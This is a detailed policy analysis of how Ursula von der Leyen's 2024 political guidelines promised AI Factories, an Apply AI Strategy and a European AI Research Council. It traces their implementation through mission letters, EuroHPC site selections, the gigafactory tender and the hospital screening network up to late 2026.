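# Ursula von der Leyen's 2024–2029 political guidelines and their commitments on AI

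## What von der Leyen promised on AI in July 2024

Ursula von der Leyen, a German Christian Democrat, has been President of the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), since December 2019. On 18 July 2024 the European Parliament elected her to a second five-year term. She ran on a programme of about thirty pages, known as her political guidelines and titled *Europe's Choice* (2024). Most of it concerns defence, industry, migration, farming and the budget, but one page contains three promises on artificial intelligence: supercomputers for AI start-ups ("AI Factories"), a strategy for getting companies and public services to use AI ("Apply AI"), and a European AI Research Council modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund jointly.

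### What a Commission President can promise

The Commission has 27 members, one from each EU country. According to the European Union's *European Commission* page, the President sets the overall direction and decides who handles which policy area. The Commission manages EU programmes and spending. It alone drafts EU laws, but it cannot pass them. Under the Treaty on European Union (European Union, 2020), Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, jointly adopt laws and budgets. Under the same treaty, member states keep every power they have not given to the EU, including the running of hospitals, schools and most public research.

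The three promises differed in how far von der Leyen could keep them without outside approval. The Commission can adopt a strategy by itself, because a strategy only states plans and needs only the commissioners' agreement. It can also direct money within existing programmes. But it needs the consent of others for a new fund in the next long-term budget, a new EU body with its own legal basis, or a supercomputer that a national government helps to pay for.

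A candidate for Commission President issues guidelines to win votes in Parliament. National leaders nominate the candidate, who then needs the support of a majority of Parliament's members, which in July 2024 was 360 out of 719. The European Parliament's *Decision on the election of the President of the Commission* (2024) records 401 votes for von der Leyen and 284 against. Around 45 of her votes came from the Greens, according to Agence Europe's *Ursula von der Leyen re-elected as head of EU institution*, so she would probably have fallen just short without them. In *Confirmation hearings 2024* (2024), Levente Kocsis of the data firm Eulytix and Eric Maurice of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, saw in the guidelines the priorities of the parties whose votes she needed, alongside those of the national leaders.

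No law obliges von der Leyen to carry out the programme, so nobody can go to court if, for example, the AI Research Council is never created. The guidelines do carry weight inside the Commission, since its President sets the guidelines within which it works, according to *EU-Actors*, a guide from ZEI, a research centre at the University of Bonn. Von der Leyen herself called them "not an exhaustive work programme". De Petris, Eckhardt and colleagues (2024) at the German think tank cep, in *The Political Guidelines 2024-2029 of the European Commission "von der Leyen II"*, treated them as a general direction that the Commission still had to turn into concrete work. The pressure on her to follow them is political, because the Commission answers to Parliament, which can vote it out.

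Von der Leyen measures her record against her guidelines. In September 2023, she told Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* that the EU had delivered more than 90% of her 2019 programme. That was her own count, and such a count leaves room for interpretation. For example, in 2019 she had promised a legislative approach to AI within her first 100 days in office, and in the 2023 speech she cited the AI Act, the EU law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, as the result. The Commission published a discussion paper on AI within those 100 days but did not propose the law until April 2021, more than sixteen months into the term.

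### The AI passage, clause by clause

The 2024 promises on AI are on page 10 of the guidelines, in the chapter on prosperity and competitiveness, under a heading about spreading digital technology. Von der Leyen argues there that Europe is less productive than its direct competitors, and that a central reason is that its companies adopt digital technology too slowly.

Von der Leyen begins the AI paragraphs by claiming that Europe is "already leading the way" on making AI safer and tackling the risks of its misuse. She credits this to "our Artificial Intelligence", where the word "Act" seems to be missing. She then writes that "we must now focus our efforts" on becoming a global leader in AI innovation, and makes three promises, ordered from most to least firm.

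On AI Factories, she wrote that "in the first 100 days, we will ensure access" to supercomputing capacity for AI start-ups and industry. This is the strongest wording of the three because it commits to a result, sets a deadline and names the beneficiaries. She also specified that the capacity would be "new" and "tailored", so time on existing machines would arguably fall short. The promise was still fairly safe, since she had announced in the 2023 speech that the EU would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups, and that work was already under way. She did not say how many companies would get access or how much computing time they would receive.

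Von der Leyen promised that the Commission would "develop" an Apply AI strategy with member states, industry and civil society, to boost new industrial uses of AI and improve public services, "such as healthcare". She set no deadline. On a strict reading, the Commission keeps this promise once it publishes the strategy. Whether factories and hospitals then use more AI depends mostly on people outside the Commission.

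The Research Council is the most ambitious of the AI commitments, but its wording is the weakest. Von der Leyen wrote "I will propose to set up" the council, where Europe could "pool all of our resources", similar to CERN. Elsewhere in the guidelines she uses "I will propose" for measures that others must approve, such as tripling the number of EU border guards or revising the EU's procurement law. A formal proposal would therefore fulfil the commitment as worded, even if governments then rejected it.

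It is also hard to tell what von der Leyen meant to propose. CERN is a laboratory with shared machines and its own staff, established by its own treaty outside the EU. A research council usually hands out grants, as the existing European Research Council does, and she promised to expand that council on the same page. Her one sentence on the AI Research Council mentions both models without choosing between them, and it doesn't specify a legal form, seat or staff.

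The 100 days are the only number attached to the three promises. She gave no budget, no number of sites or chips, and no target for the share of companies using AI by 2029. Other commitments in the guidelines do have figures, such as a force of 30,000 border guards and a 90% cut in emissions by 2040. The big sums in EU announcements on AI came later. For example, InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion, dates from February 2025, according to *The policy priorities of the von der Leyen II Commission* (Sheil, 2025). That paper, from the European Parliament's research service, is also the source for several dates below.

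AI played little part in the vote, judging by von der Leyen's speech. In her *Statement at the European Parliament Plenary*, just before the members voted, she mentioned AI twice, once among the technologies that Europe should make at home and once as a source of strain for workers. She mentioned none of the three promises.

### The smaller pledges

Other commitments that touch on AI are scattered through the guidelines, most of them in softer terms:

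- A European Data Union Strategy would give companies and administrations a simpler legal framework for sharing data "at scale", while keeping high standards of privacy. Von der Leyen presented it as support for AI development, on the ground that too many European companies struggle to get the data they need.
- A European Competitiveness Fund would invest in strategic technologies, "from AI to space". It belongs to the EU's next long-term budget, so it can pay for nothing before 2028. The Commission proposed a fund of €409 billion in July 2025, and the amount is for Parliament and the member states to settle.
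- On working life, the Commission would look at "AI management", meaning software that assigns, monitors or assesses people's work. She promised initiatives on the subject, though no law on it.
- On deepfakes in elections, the Commission would see to it that the AI Act's transparency requirements take effect, and would strengthen its approach to AI-made content more generally.
- On existing digital law, it would "ramp up and intensify" enforcement of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which set duties for large online platforms.

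Two of these five are about applying existing EU rules. In July 2024, von der Leyen turned towards innovation without promising to loosen digital law, although elsewhere in the guidelines she promised to simplify EU legislation across the board.

### What happened to the risk from advanced AI

In the September 2023 speech, von der Leyen told Parliament that hundreds of AI developers and academics had warned that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". She also called for a scientific panel on AI like the one that advises governments on climate change. Her July 2024 guidelines included neither the warning nor the panel.

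The guidelines contain nothing on extinction, on losing control of AI systems, or on dangers specific to the most capable models. The section on preparedness covers chemical, biological and nuclear threats but doesn't connect them to AI. The closest passage is on page 28, where von der Leyen discusses reforming the United Nations and writes that digital questions need "strong safeguards and a new form of governance", without naming AI.

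This is only limited evidence of von der Leyen's priorities. The AI Act, which already included duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, entered into force two weeks after the vote, so there was less left to promise. In her later instructions to her technology commissioner, she also mentioned making AI "safer and more trustworthy" and a leading role for the EU in governing it worldwide. Still, a programme shows where a politician wants new effort to go, and hers included no new effort on this kind of AI risk.

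### From promises to tasks

On 17 September 2024 von der Leyen named her team and sent each nominee a mission letter with instructions for the term. Kocsis and Maurice compared these letters with the guidelines, using a large language model to extract and match the text. They counted 194 promises and found more than 95% of them sufficiently covered in at least one letter, though this doesn't measure whether the promises were kept. They also warned that von der Leyen had spread related tasks over many commissioners, which risked overlaps and bottlenecks.

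The AI promises support both findings, since all three reached a letter and some of the wording changed. Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish former member of the European Parliament, became Executive Vice-President for technology, security and democracy. Her letter, from the European Commission (2024), repeats the 100-day deadline for AI Factories but drops the word "new" from the description of the capacity, leaving only "tailored". It assigns her the Apply AI Strategy in nearly the same words as the guidelines, and also the Data Union Strategy. It adds a law not mentioned in the guidelines, a Cloud and AI Development Act to increase Europe's computing capacity. Von der Leyen took that idea from the report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank.

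The Research Council fared worse because no one was put in charge of it. Virkkunen was to "help set up" the body, and the letter from the European Commission (2024) to Ekaterina Zaharieva, a former Bulgarian foreign minister and now the commissioner for start-ups, research and innovation, gives her the same task in the same words. Zaharieva's letter keeps the phrase about pooling all resources, but neither letter includes the comparison with CERN. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Ekaterina Zaharieva* page still listed helping to set up a European AI Research Council among her responsibilities.

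Zaharieva's letter also adds a strategy to increase the use of AI by European scientists. The AI passage in the guidelines does not mention this strategy, and the letter appears to be the earliest text that does. The strategy soon changed the standing of the Research Council, which von der Leyen had proposed in July as a project in its own right. That October, in her written answers to Parliament, *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate*, Zaharieva called the Council "a key implementing element" of the science strategy. The Commission approved the science strategy in October 2025, on the same day as the Apply AI Strategy, as Virkkunen announced in her *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*.

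Parliament approved the full Commission on 27 November 2024, and it took office on 1 December, according to the European Commission's *President-elect Ursula von der Leyen* (2024) page. Counted from 1 December, the 100-day deadline for AI Factories fell around 10 March 2025.

On 9 April 2025, the Commission gathered its AI measures into one document, the AI Continent Action Plan. Virkkunen had been speaking of Europe as an "AI continent" since her written answers in October 2024, as Agence Europe noted in *Henna Virkkunen promises to pursue digital policy focused on competitiveness*. The plan is a policy statement and creates no legal duties. AIwire (2025), a trade publication, described investment in computing infrastructure as central to the plan, with AI Factories as the base. The text held by the Council of the EU also covers access to data, including "Data Labs" inside the AI Factories,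 and lists the Apply AI Strategy as forthcoming. For research, it introduces a new name, RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), which "could pool resources" for scientists. That wording is more tentative than the "will propose" von der Leyen used in July 2024.

### Four questions to ask of each promise

With wording this loose, "did she keep it?" is too blunt a question. It helps to split it into four.

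The commissioners can adopt a strategy on their own, but a new EU body or a new law also needs approval from Parliament and the Council.

To judge whether a promise is funded, readers need to know whether the money is new or comes from an existing programme, and whether anyone has committed it. EU announcements often give the sum that the Commission hopes to "mobilise", which can include private investment that no investor has yet agreed to make.

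For the two projects to count as operating, start-ups should be able to run their work on the supercomputer, and scientists should be able to apply to the institute and get an answer.

A commitment has an effect if companies, public services or laboratories do something they would not otherwise have done. Evidence of this arrives last and is the hardest to attribute to any one policy. Since von der Leyen set no targets in July 2024, any effect has to be measured against other sources, such as official statistics on how many European companies use AI.

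## AI Factories: supercomputers for start-ups and industry

The promise on AI Factories is the easiest of the three to check because it had a deadline, around 10 March 2025. By then the EU had chosen seven sites, but none had a new supercomputer. It has since chosen twelve more and started on a much larger kind of site, the AI gigafactory, which is also running late.

### What an AI Factory consists of

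An AI Factory is a publicly funded supercomputing site with support services for start-ups, companies and researchers who build AI. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is in charge of the AI Factories. Through it, the EU, national governments and industry jointly buy and run supercomputers.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026) lists the parts of an AI Factory. At the centre is a supercomputer with many graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing needed to train and run AI models. A Data Lab gives users access to good data and a secure way to reuse industrial data. The factory also offers cloud services and has staff who train users and help them with programming. Countries without their own supercomputer can open an "antenna", a national support office whose users compute remotely on another country's system. EuroHPC has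 selected 13 antennas.

The EU and the participating countries share the cost of the AI Factories. According to the news site EUbusiness, they put the cost of the first seven sites at €1.5 billion, and the EU took its half from existing programmes, using Digital Europe for the machines and the research programme Horizon Europe for the services. Individual machines are funded the same way. EuroHPC and a group of six countries will split the €387.8 million cost of Finland's LUMI-AI equally, as the Finnish computing centre CSC announced in *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*.

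Start-ups apply to EuroHPC for computing time and can choose the site and type of access that suit their project, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. Industrial users have three tracks, named Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale. A dedicated industrial group selects the projects, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), and the aim is quick access with little paperwork. Scientists have their own tracks, where peer review takes four months for a regular project and six for the largest. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* page says small and medium-sized companies get the support free.

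### Already under way in July 2024

The EU passed the legal basis for von der Leyen's promise shortly before she made it. The Commission proposed amending the EuroHPC regulation in January 2024, and national ministers adopted the change in June, a month before her re-election. According to the Council of the EU, the amendment allowed EuroHPC to buy, upgrade and run AI Factories and gave start-ups and smaller companies access to them.

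The search for sites also began under the old Commission, in September 2024. EUbusiness reported that Thierry Breton, then commissioner for the internal market, presented the factories as a "one-stop shop" for AI start-ups. The new Commission still had to choose the sites, buy the supercomputers and give companies access.

### Three rounds, 19 sites

EuroHPC has chosen the sites in three rounds:

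| Round | Sites | Location |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 7 | Athens, Barcelona, Bissen (Luxembourg), Bologna, Kajaani (Finland), Linköping, Stuttgart |
| March 2025 | 6 | Austria, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Poland, Slovenia |
| October 2025 | 6 | Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain |

The French technology site ActuIA reported the second round, and EuroHPC JU (2025) announced the third on 10 October. The 19 sites are in 16 countries, as Germany, Poland and Spain have two each. By March 2026, EuroHPC put the money mobilised for all factories and antennas at €2.6 billion, which leaves about €1.1 billion for the antennas and the factories after the first seven. Its figure of around €10 billion for 2021 to 2027 also includes Europe's other shared supercomputers.

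The number of sites is a poor measure of capacity. EuroHPC JU expects the largest to have around 25,000 advanced AI processors each, and Luxembourg's planned machine to have just over 2,100. The one planned in Kraków will have just over 1,000, according to W.Media's *€70 Million Gaia AI Factory to be established in Poland* (2026).

### The 100-day test

Seven sites had been through selection by 10 March 2025, so on that count the Commission was on time.

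The Commission was probably a few weeks late in offering start-ups time on existing machines through the AI Factories. EuroHPC's older supercomputers had been open to users since December 2021, but the Barcelona factory has supported start-ups only since April 2025, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). The common application portal opened after the second selection round, since there were 13 factories when a notice from EuroCC Greece, a national supercomputing centre, announced it.

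New machines took far longer. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood noted in *European sovereign AI* that the first seven sites were due to operate by 2025. But according to EuroHPC's own overview, ten of the 19 sites still had no machine to offer in January 2026, only plans for one. Six were lending time on older systems while they waited for new ones. The other three relied on large supercomputers in Germany, Greece and France, of which only the German one, JUPITER, was close to full production, so at most seven of the 19 sites had a working machine at the end of 2025.

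JUPITER is the biggest addition so far. The EU and Germany jointly invested €500 million in it, according to ICT Business' *Europe Enters the Exascale Supercomputing League with JUPITER*, and it serves climate scientists as well as AI developers. It officially opened on 5 September 2025, and its AI Factory started that November, as the consortium reported in *JUPITER AI Factory gets underway*.

The first part of any EuroHPC machine designed from the ground up for AI arrived in June 2026, fifteen months after the deadline. It is an extension of the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna, with 1,328 GPUs, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). Most other sites had only just ordered their machines by then. EuroHPC signed the contract for Barcelona's upgrade in January 2026, for Stuttgart's machine in March, for Linköping's in April and for Luxembourg's in July. It expected Stuttgart's machine to start operating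 in the second half of 2026. LUMI-AI is due in the second half of 2027.

Whether von der Leyen kept the promise therefore depends on the word "new", which Virkkunen's mission letter left out. No new machine was running by the deadline, but the letter did not require one, and by its wording the Commission was only slightly late.

### Who uses them

EuroHPC reports that 2,334 projects have received computing time on its supercomputers since 2021. That total covers all users, including the scientists for whom the machines were first built, so it doesn't show how many start-ups the AI Factories have served. When the Commission marked a year of the AI Continent Action Plan in April 2026, it cited the number of sites, 19 factories and 13 antennas, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. Many of those sites did not yet have their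 machines.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, had warned about this kind of problem in May 2024. It criticised the EU's AI policy for weak coordination, poor monitoring of funded projects and a lack of investment with a quantified goal, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission's AI policy*. Heise online's *EU Court of Auditors* reported that the auditors also found the investment targets vague and outdated. The audit came before EuroHPC had chosen any AI Factory, so it did not assess them, but von der Leyen's promise two months later also lacked a quantified goal.

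It is also unclear whether the sites suit the companies near them. The think tank interface found that most of the factories it studied cover at least five sectors each and rarely build on local strengths. The one exception it found was Stuttgart, which concentrates on industries that match the region's car-making.

### The step up to gigafactories

According to the Commission, even the largest AI Factories can develop only mid-range models. In February 2025, a month before the 100 days ended, von der Leyen launched InvestAI, which included €20 billion for up to five gigafactories, according to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*. Each gigafactory was to have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. EuroHPC estimates that one costs €4–5 billion.

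Companies and governments showed a lot of interest at first. In *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest* (2025), the Commission announced that by June 2025 it had received 76 proposals for gigafactories at 60 sites in 16 countries. These proposals did not commit anyone to spending money. At the start of 2026, the Council adopted Regulation 2026/150, which extended EuroHPC's legal mandate to cover gigafactories. On 30 July, EuroHPC opened the bidding for up to seven of them.

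The public side will not pay to build them. EuroHPC and the member states will buy computing time once the sites are running, as EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) explains, and the winning companies must raise the construction money themselves. The guaranteed income is meant to make that easier. The tender has two lots, whose terms Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* and the EU's own Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) set out:

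| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum chips per site, phase one | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips per site, phase two | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, phase one | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase two | up to €400 million more | up to €800 million more |
| Participating countries | Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |

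Four of the seven sites could have as few as 75,000 chips, fewer than the original definition of a gigafactory required. Several news reports incorrectly gave 100,000 as the minimum for all seven.

The headline budget is €30 billion, of which €10 billion is public money and €20 billion is what the Commission hopes to attract from private investors. The EU's half of the public money, shown in the table, is €1 billion in phase one and €4 billion in phase two, and member states have to match it. The digital policy group Open Future pointed out in *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) that only the first €1 billion from the EU is firm, because the other €4 billion depends on a long-term budget that member states have yet to agree. National pledges are also conditional. EuroHPC JU explained before the call that a country whose own site loses owes nothing, though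 it may choose to support another.

### Deadlines and bidders

EuroHPC had planned to open the bidding in February 2026 "or later", and then in spring. The delay affected the funding because several countries had wanted to use money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. They had to commit that money by June 2026, as the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) warned in March, but the tender opened a month after that deadline.

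The closing date has also moved, first from 12 November 2026 to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that this extension followed a lack of bids, though a lack of bids three weeks before a deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU moved the Lot 1 deadline again, to 4 February 2027, so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their money. It kept 3 December for Lot 2. In its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), EuroHPC JU also told everyone who had already submitted or drafted a bid to start again under new links, for technical reasons.

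Some bidders have announced themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton plan a joint site across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. The Czech company České Radiokomunikace is already building a large data centre near Prague and wants to expand it into a gigafactory. Its project manager, Jan Kavalírek, complained that another unexpected delay did not look very professional, according to Jan Sedlák in *Sliby vs. realita*.

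Von der Leyen seems to share the impatience. On 30 November 2026, when she received a report on industrial AI from her special envoy Jim Hagemann Snabe, she said the gigafactories could not be delayed any further, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. EuroHPC plans to choose the winners in early 2027, so as of early December no gigafactory has a contract.

The sites are supposed to start operating within 18 months of signing, and the Commission was aiming for mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). The two extensions have delayed Lot 1 by twelve weeks. Unless EuroHPC makes up the time, the Lot 1 sites would start around autumn 2028, with the smaller number of chips planned for phase one.

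### How much computing this would add

The seven gigafactories would more than double the EU's present AI computing power, according to *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). As a rough check, if each of the 19 AI Factories counts as one unit and each gigafactory as four, the gigafactories would add 28 units to the present 19, bringing the total to about 2.5 times today's capacity.

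But this assumes that the present sites have equal capacity, when they vary widely. EuroHPC sizes the gigafactories against its most powerful factory, not an average one. Counting chips gives a much larger increase. EuroHPC had about 30,000 GPUs running in January 2026 and another 27,000 on the way. The gigafactories would add at least 220,000 in phase one and reach 600,000 in phase two, roughly ten times EuroHPC's running and incoming GPUs combined. This count doesn't adjust for differences between chip generations, and it excludes most of the machines that the AI Factories have on order. Still, "more than double" looks like a conservative estimate for the public network if all seven sites reach full size.

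Europe has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Snabe's report, which proposes raising that share to 15% by 2030. If all European capacity, public and private, grew 2.5 times while the rest of the world built nothing, Europe's share would rise from 5% to about 12%. The rest of the world is building quickly, so growth on that scale would leave Europe well short of 15%.

### Objections and replies

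The Commission told Parliament in June 2026 that electricity in the EU can cost two to three times as much as in the US or China. EuroHPC expects each gigafactory to draw 100 to 250 megawatts, and it requires bidders to show that they have enough power and use it efficiently. Efficiency reduces the amount of electricity they need but doesn't lower its price. Location can help, since Finland, for example, has relatively cheap low-carbon electricity. Virkkunen argues that Europe needs the computing power anyway, and called access to it "a strategic necessity".

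The chips will still come from America, as Stan (2026) objected on the day of the launch in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*. LUMI-AI will also use American chips, although its manufacturer, Bull, belongs to the French state, according to The Next Web's *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to secure supply, which makes shortages less likely but leaves the dependence in place. It also argues that large, predictable orders will encourage companies to design AI processors in Europe and "in due course" to make them there. That could reduce the dependence, but probably too late for the first phase.

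It's also unclear who will use all this capacity. The EU's purchases can cover at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, as Open Future explained in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). If member states match that exactly, about two thirds of the cost must be recovered from other customers. EuroHPC asks bidders for evidence of demand, such as letters of intent, and lets them sign up large American cloud companies as anchor customers. Those companies' services may be exempt from the sites' sovereignty conditions. Open Future worries that a project meant to reduce Europe's reliance on these firms could end up depending on their business. As a safeguard, EuroHPC requires a site with a few dominant customers to present a plan, with dates, for finding more European ones.

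Seven sites may also be too few to catch up with the US. Europe received only 5 to 6% of the world's private AI investment in 2025, according to Snabe's report, and American developers produced 59 notable models that year, compared with two from Europe (including Britain). Von der Leyen concedes that Europe may be behind on the most advanced models. She wants the gigafactories so that European companies can train their own, and warns that relying on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress at the mercy of others.

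## The Apply AI Strategy: getting companies and public services to use AI

AI Factories mainly serve organisations that build AI. The second promise was aimed at the far larger number of companies, hospitals and public offices that could use AI. The Commission kept this promise, as worded, by adopting the Apply AI Strategy on 8 October 2025, but it is much harder to show that the strategy has led anyone to use AI.

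### How the Commission prepared it

To prepare the strategy, the Commission held a public consultation and 17 sector meetings, listed in its *Annexes to the Apply AI Strategy* (2025). The first meeting, on energy, took place in September 2024, before the new Commission took office. Nine of the meetings were open to all and drew about 2,900 participants, 800 of them at the public sector meeting. The other eight were for experts only. Chief executives attended two political meetings in June and July 2025, and representatives of consumers and employees joined the second.

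Some industries had much less say than others. Manufacturing has 2.2 million companies, most of them small, but its two expert meetings had about 25 participants in total. Companies could also respond to the public consultation.

### What the strategy contains

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) has measures for ten industries and the public sector. Each area has one or more "flagships", and the annexes give each flagship a target date. These are some of the main ones:

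| Area | Measure | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare and medicines | Network of AI-supported screening centres | Spring 2027 |
| Robotics | Programme to bring robot makers and users together | From late 2025 |
| Manufacturing and construction | Advanced AI models and agents for factories | Late 2026 |
| Defence, security and space | Secure computing for military and space AI | Late 2026 |
| Transport | Self-driving services in selected cities | Late 2026 |
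| Telecoms | Shared AI platform for network operators | Late 2026 |
| Energy | AI models to forecast and balance the power system | From early 2026 |
| Climate and environment | Open-source model of the Earth system | From late 2025 |
| Farming and food | Platform for AI farming tools | Early 2027 |
| Culture and media | Small studios for AI-assisted film production | Early 2027 |
| Public sector | Toolbox of reusable AI software | Spring 2026 |

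Other measures apply to every sector. Many small companies fear that AI is too complicated or too expensive, so the Commission has turned its network of more than 250 local digital advice centres into "Experience Centres for AI". An AI Skills Academy is to offer training for particular jobs. Companies unsure about their duties under the AI Act can use a service desk with an online compliance checker. The strategy also includes a Frontier AI Initiative to develop the most capable models in Europe.

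The Commission announced a "single governance mechanism" with several parts to oversee the strategy. The Apply AI Alliance, an existing forum that was renamed and given a wider role, lets companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss obstacles in their sector with officials. An AI Observatory is to track the effects of AI on each industry and on jobs. Member states continue to meet in the AI Board, which the AI Act created. None of these bodies can make a government or a company carry out the strategy, and the Commission only "calls for" member states to bring their national AI plans into line with it.

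### What "AI first" asks of an organisation

The strategy's main idea is an "AI first policy". An organisation that adopts it considers AI early when it has a problem to solve, weighs the benefits against the risks, and builds on European products. For example, a town hall with a backlog of building permits would consider whether AI could sort the applications, check whether it might treat some applicants unfairly, and look for a European tool, ideally open source.

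The policy is only advice, so nobody has to adopt it, report on it or justify a decision not to use AI. Many public bodies had started using AI before the strategy existed. In a survey that the Commission cites, 52% of public managers said their administration already had at least one AI system in place.

The Commission says it wants to lead by example. All its staff can use an in-house text generator, GPT@EC, and it keeps an internal register that classifies its AI systems by risk. These practices arguably illustrate "AI first" more clearly than anything in the strategy's main text.

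The strategy aims to get organisations to use AI soon and to create demand for European suppliers. These aims can conflict. A hospital that finds an American product better or cheaper has to choose which aim to follow, and the strategy has no rule for making that choice.

IndustriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, welcomed the plan to boost AI made in Europe and said it was looking forward to the strategy, but stressed that European AI must be trustworthy and safe. The Commission acknowledges that workers worry about losing their jobs or having them get worse. It promises to monitor the effects and to offer training to people whose jobs are at risk.

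### Where the €1 billion comes from

The Commission says it is "mobilising around EUR 1 billion" to carry out the strategy. The money comes from existing programmes, of which the strategy names four: Horizon Europe, Digital Europe, EU4Health, and Creative Europe, which covers culture and media. Horizon Europe and Digital Europe also help pay for the AI Factories. The strategy gives no breakdown of the money by programme or sector.

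All four belong to the EU budget for 2021 to 2027, so the strategy did not increase what the EU could spend. At most it redirected money towards AI, and some of that money was already going there. For example, COMPASS-AI, a project that writes guidelines for using AI in hospitals, came from a 2024 EU4Health call. Without a breakdown, it is impossible to tell how much of the €1 billion would have gone to AI anyway.

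The sum is also small for the task. An equal split would give each of the eleven areas about €90 million. If manufacturing got the whole sum, it would receive about €450 per company. The Commission expects the money to attract further investment but does not estimate how much.

Lawyers at Bird & Bird made a related criticism, according to *The EU begins recruiting hospitals for AI-powered screening centers* (2026), an article in the health technology press. They argued that the strategy emphasises governance structures and centres of expertise more than defined investment targets. The Commission has promised to propose a target for public and private investment in AI, based on the Observatory's findings. Waiting for those findings is reasonable, but it meant that the strategy started without a target.

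### The screening centres: what 350 members have signed up to

The network of screening centres is a good test of the strategy because the Commission has reported on it in some detail. Von der Leyen announced it in Turin on 3 October 2025, five days before the strategy came out. Agence Europe's *Ursula von der Leyen announces creation of future European medical network* (2025) noted that the details and funding were still unclear then.

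In February 2026, the Commission began recruiting healthcare organisations that had deployed AI or were "preparing to introduce AI in the near future", according to its *Join the European Network of AI-Powered Advanced Screening Centres* (2026). Almost 270 organisations from the EU and neighbouring countries joined in the first round, according to the Commission's *First meeting of the European Network of AI-Powered Advanced Screening Centres* (2026). A second round brought the total to almost 350. Von der Leyen cited that figure on 30 November and said that AI-supported screening helps doctors find more cancers early, according to Anadolu Ajansı.

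The network is ahead of the Commission's timetable, which was to set it up by spring 2027 and cover every member state by the end of 2029. All 27 were already represented by the second meeting in October 2026, according to the European Commission's *Second meeting of the European Network of AI-Powered Advanced Screening Centres*, though one hospital is enough for a country to count as represented.

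Joining seems to commit a hospital to fairly little. Members can take part in studies of how well AI tools work, try approved tools on their wards and help develop ways of testing them. Hospitals that aren't technically ready can join as observers if they commit to reaching a minimum standard by 2028. In return, members get training, early access to research results and recognition as EU reference sites.

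The practical work is voluntary too. The network has three working groups, on cancer, on cardiovascular disease, and on regulation, ethics and trust. Members can express interest in joining or leading one, and are expected to produce material such as case studies and checklists. The Commission describes the network as a "community of practice", meaning a group of professionals who learn from each other. In November it wrote that the network was moving from "initial community-building" to a more operational phase. Both meetings so far took place online, and the third is due in late January 2027.

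The EU is also funding pilots in which hospitals use AI to flag possible findings in X-rays, MRI scans and other images for a medical professional to review. These hospitals will join the network, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission opens call for AI medical imaging pilots*. The European Society of Cardiology coordinates a separate project on heart disease, which began in October 2026 with EU4Health money, according to *European initiative to accelerate AI uptake in cardiovascular care* (2026).

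The figure of 350 counts organisations that want to take part, including some that had yet to introduce AI when they applied. The number that have started using a new tool in routine care since joining would be more informative. That number will also depend on things the network doesn't control, such as whether national health systems pay for AI-supported screening and whether hospitals have the staff to run it.

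### How many companies use AI

In 2024, 13.5% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The strategy uses this figure, but Eurostat's newest figure, for 2025, is 20.0%.

The strategy can't have caused that rise, because the Commission adopted it in October 2025 and national statistical offices collect most of the answers in the first half of the year. Use was already growing quickly before then, from 8.0% of companies in 2023.

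The figures for 2026 will be the first from after the strategy was adopted, but they won't settle whether it increased companies' use of AI either. AI tools have become much better and easier to use, and companies would have bought more of them without EU help. The strategy also applies to all member states at once, so no EU country can serve as a comparison. A better test would compare companies that got help from an Experience Centre with similar companies that didn't.

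AI use also varies widely by country and company size. In 2025, 42% of companies in Denmark used AI but only about 5% in Romania, and large companies were about three times as likely to use it as small ones. Eurostat counts a company as a user if it has at least one AI technology, such as speech transcription. The share of users could therefore rise a lot while most companies work much as before.

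The strategy sets no target for this share. The EU's closest goal, set in 2022, is for 75% of companies to use cloud computing, data analytics or AI by 2030, and a company can count towards it without using any AI.

### Data, and the changes to the AI Act

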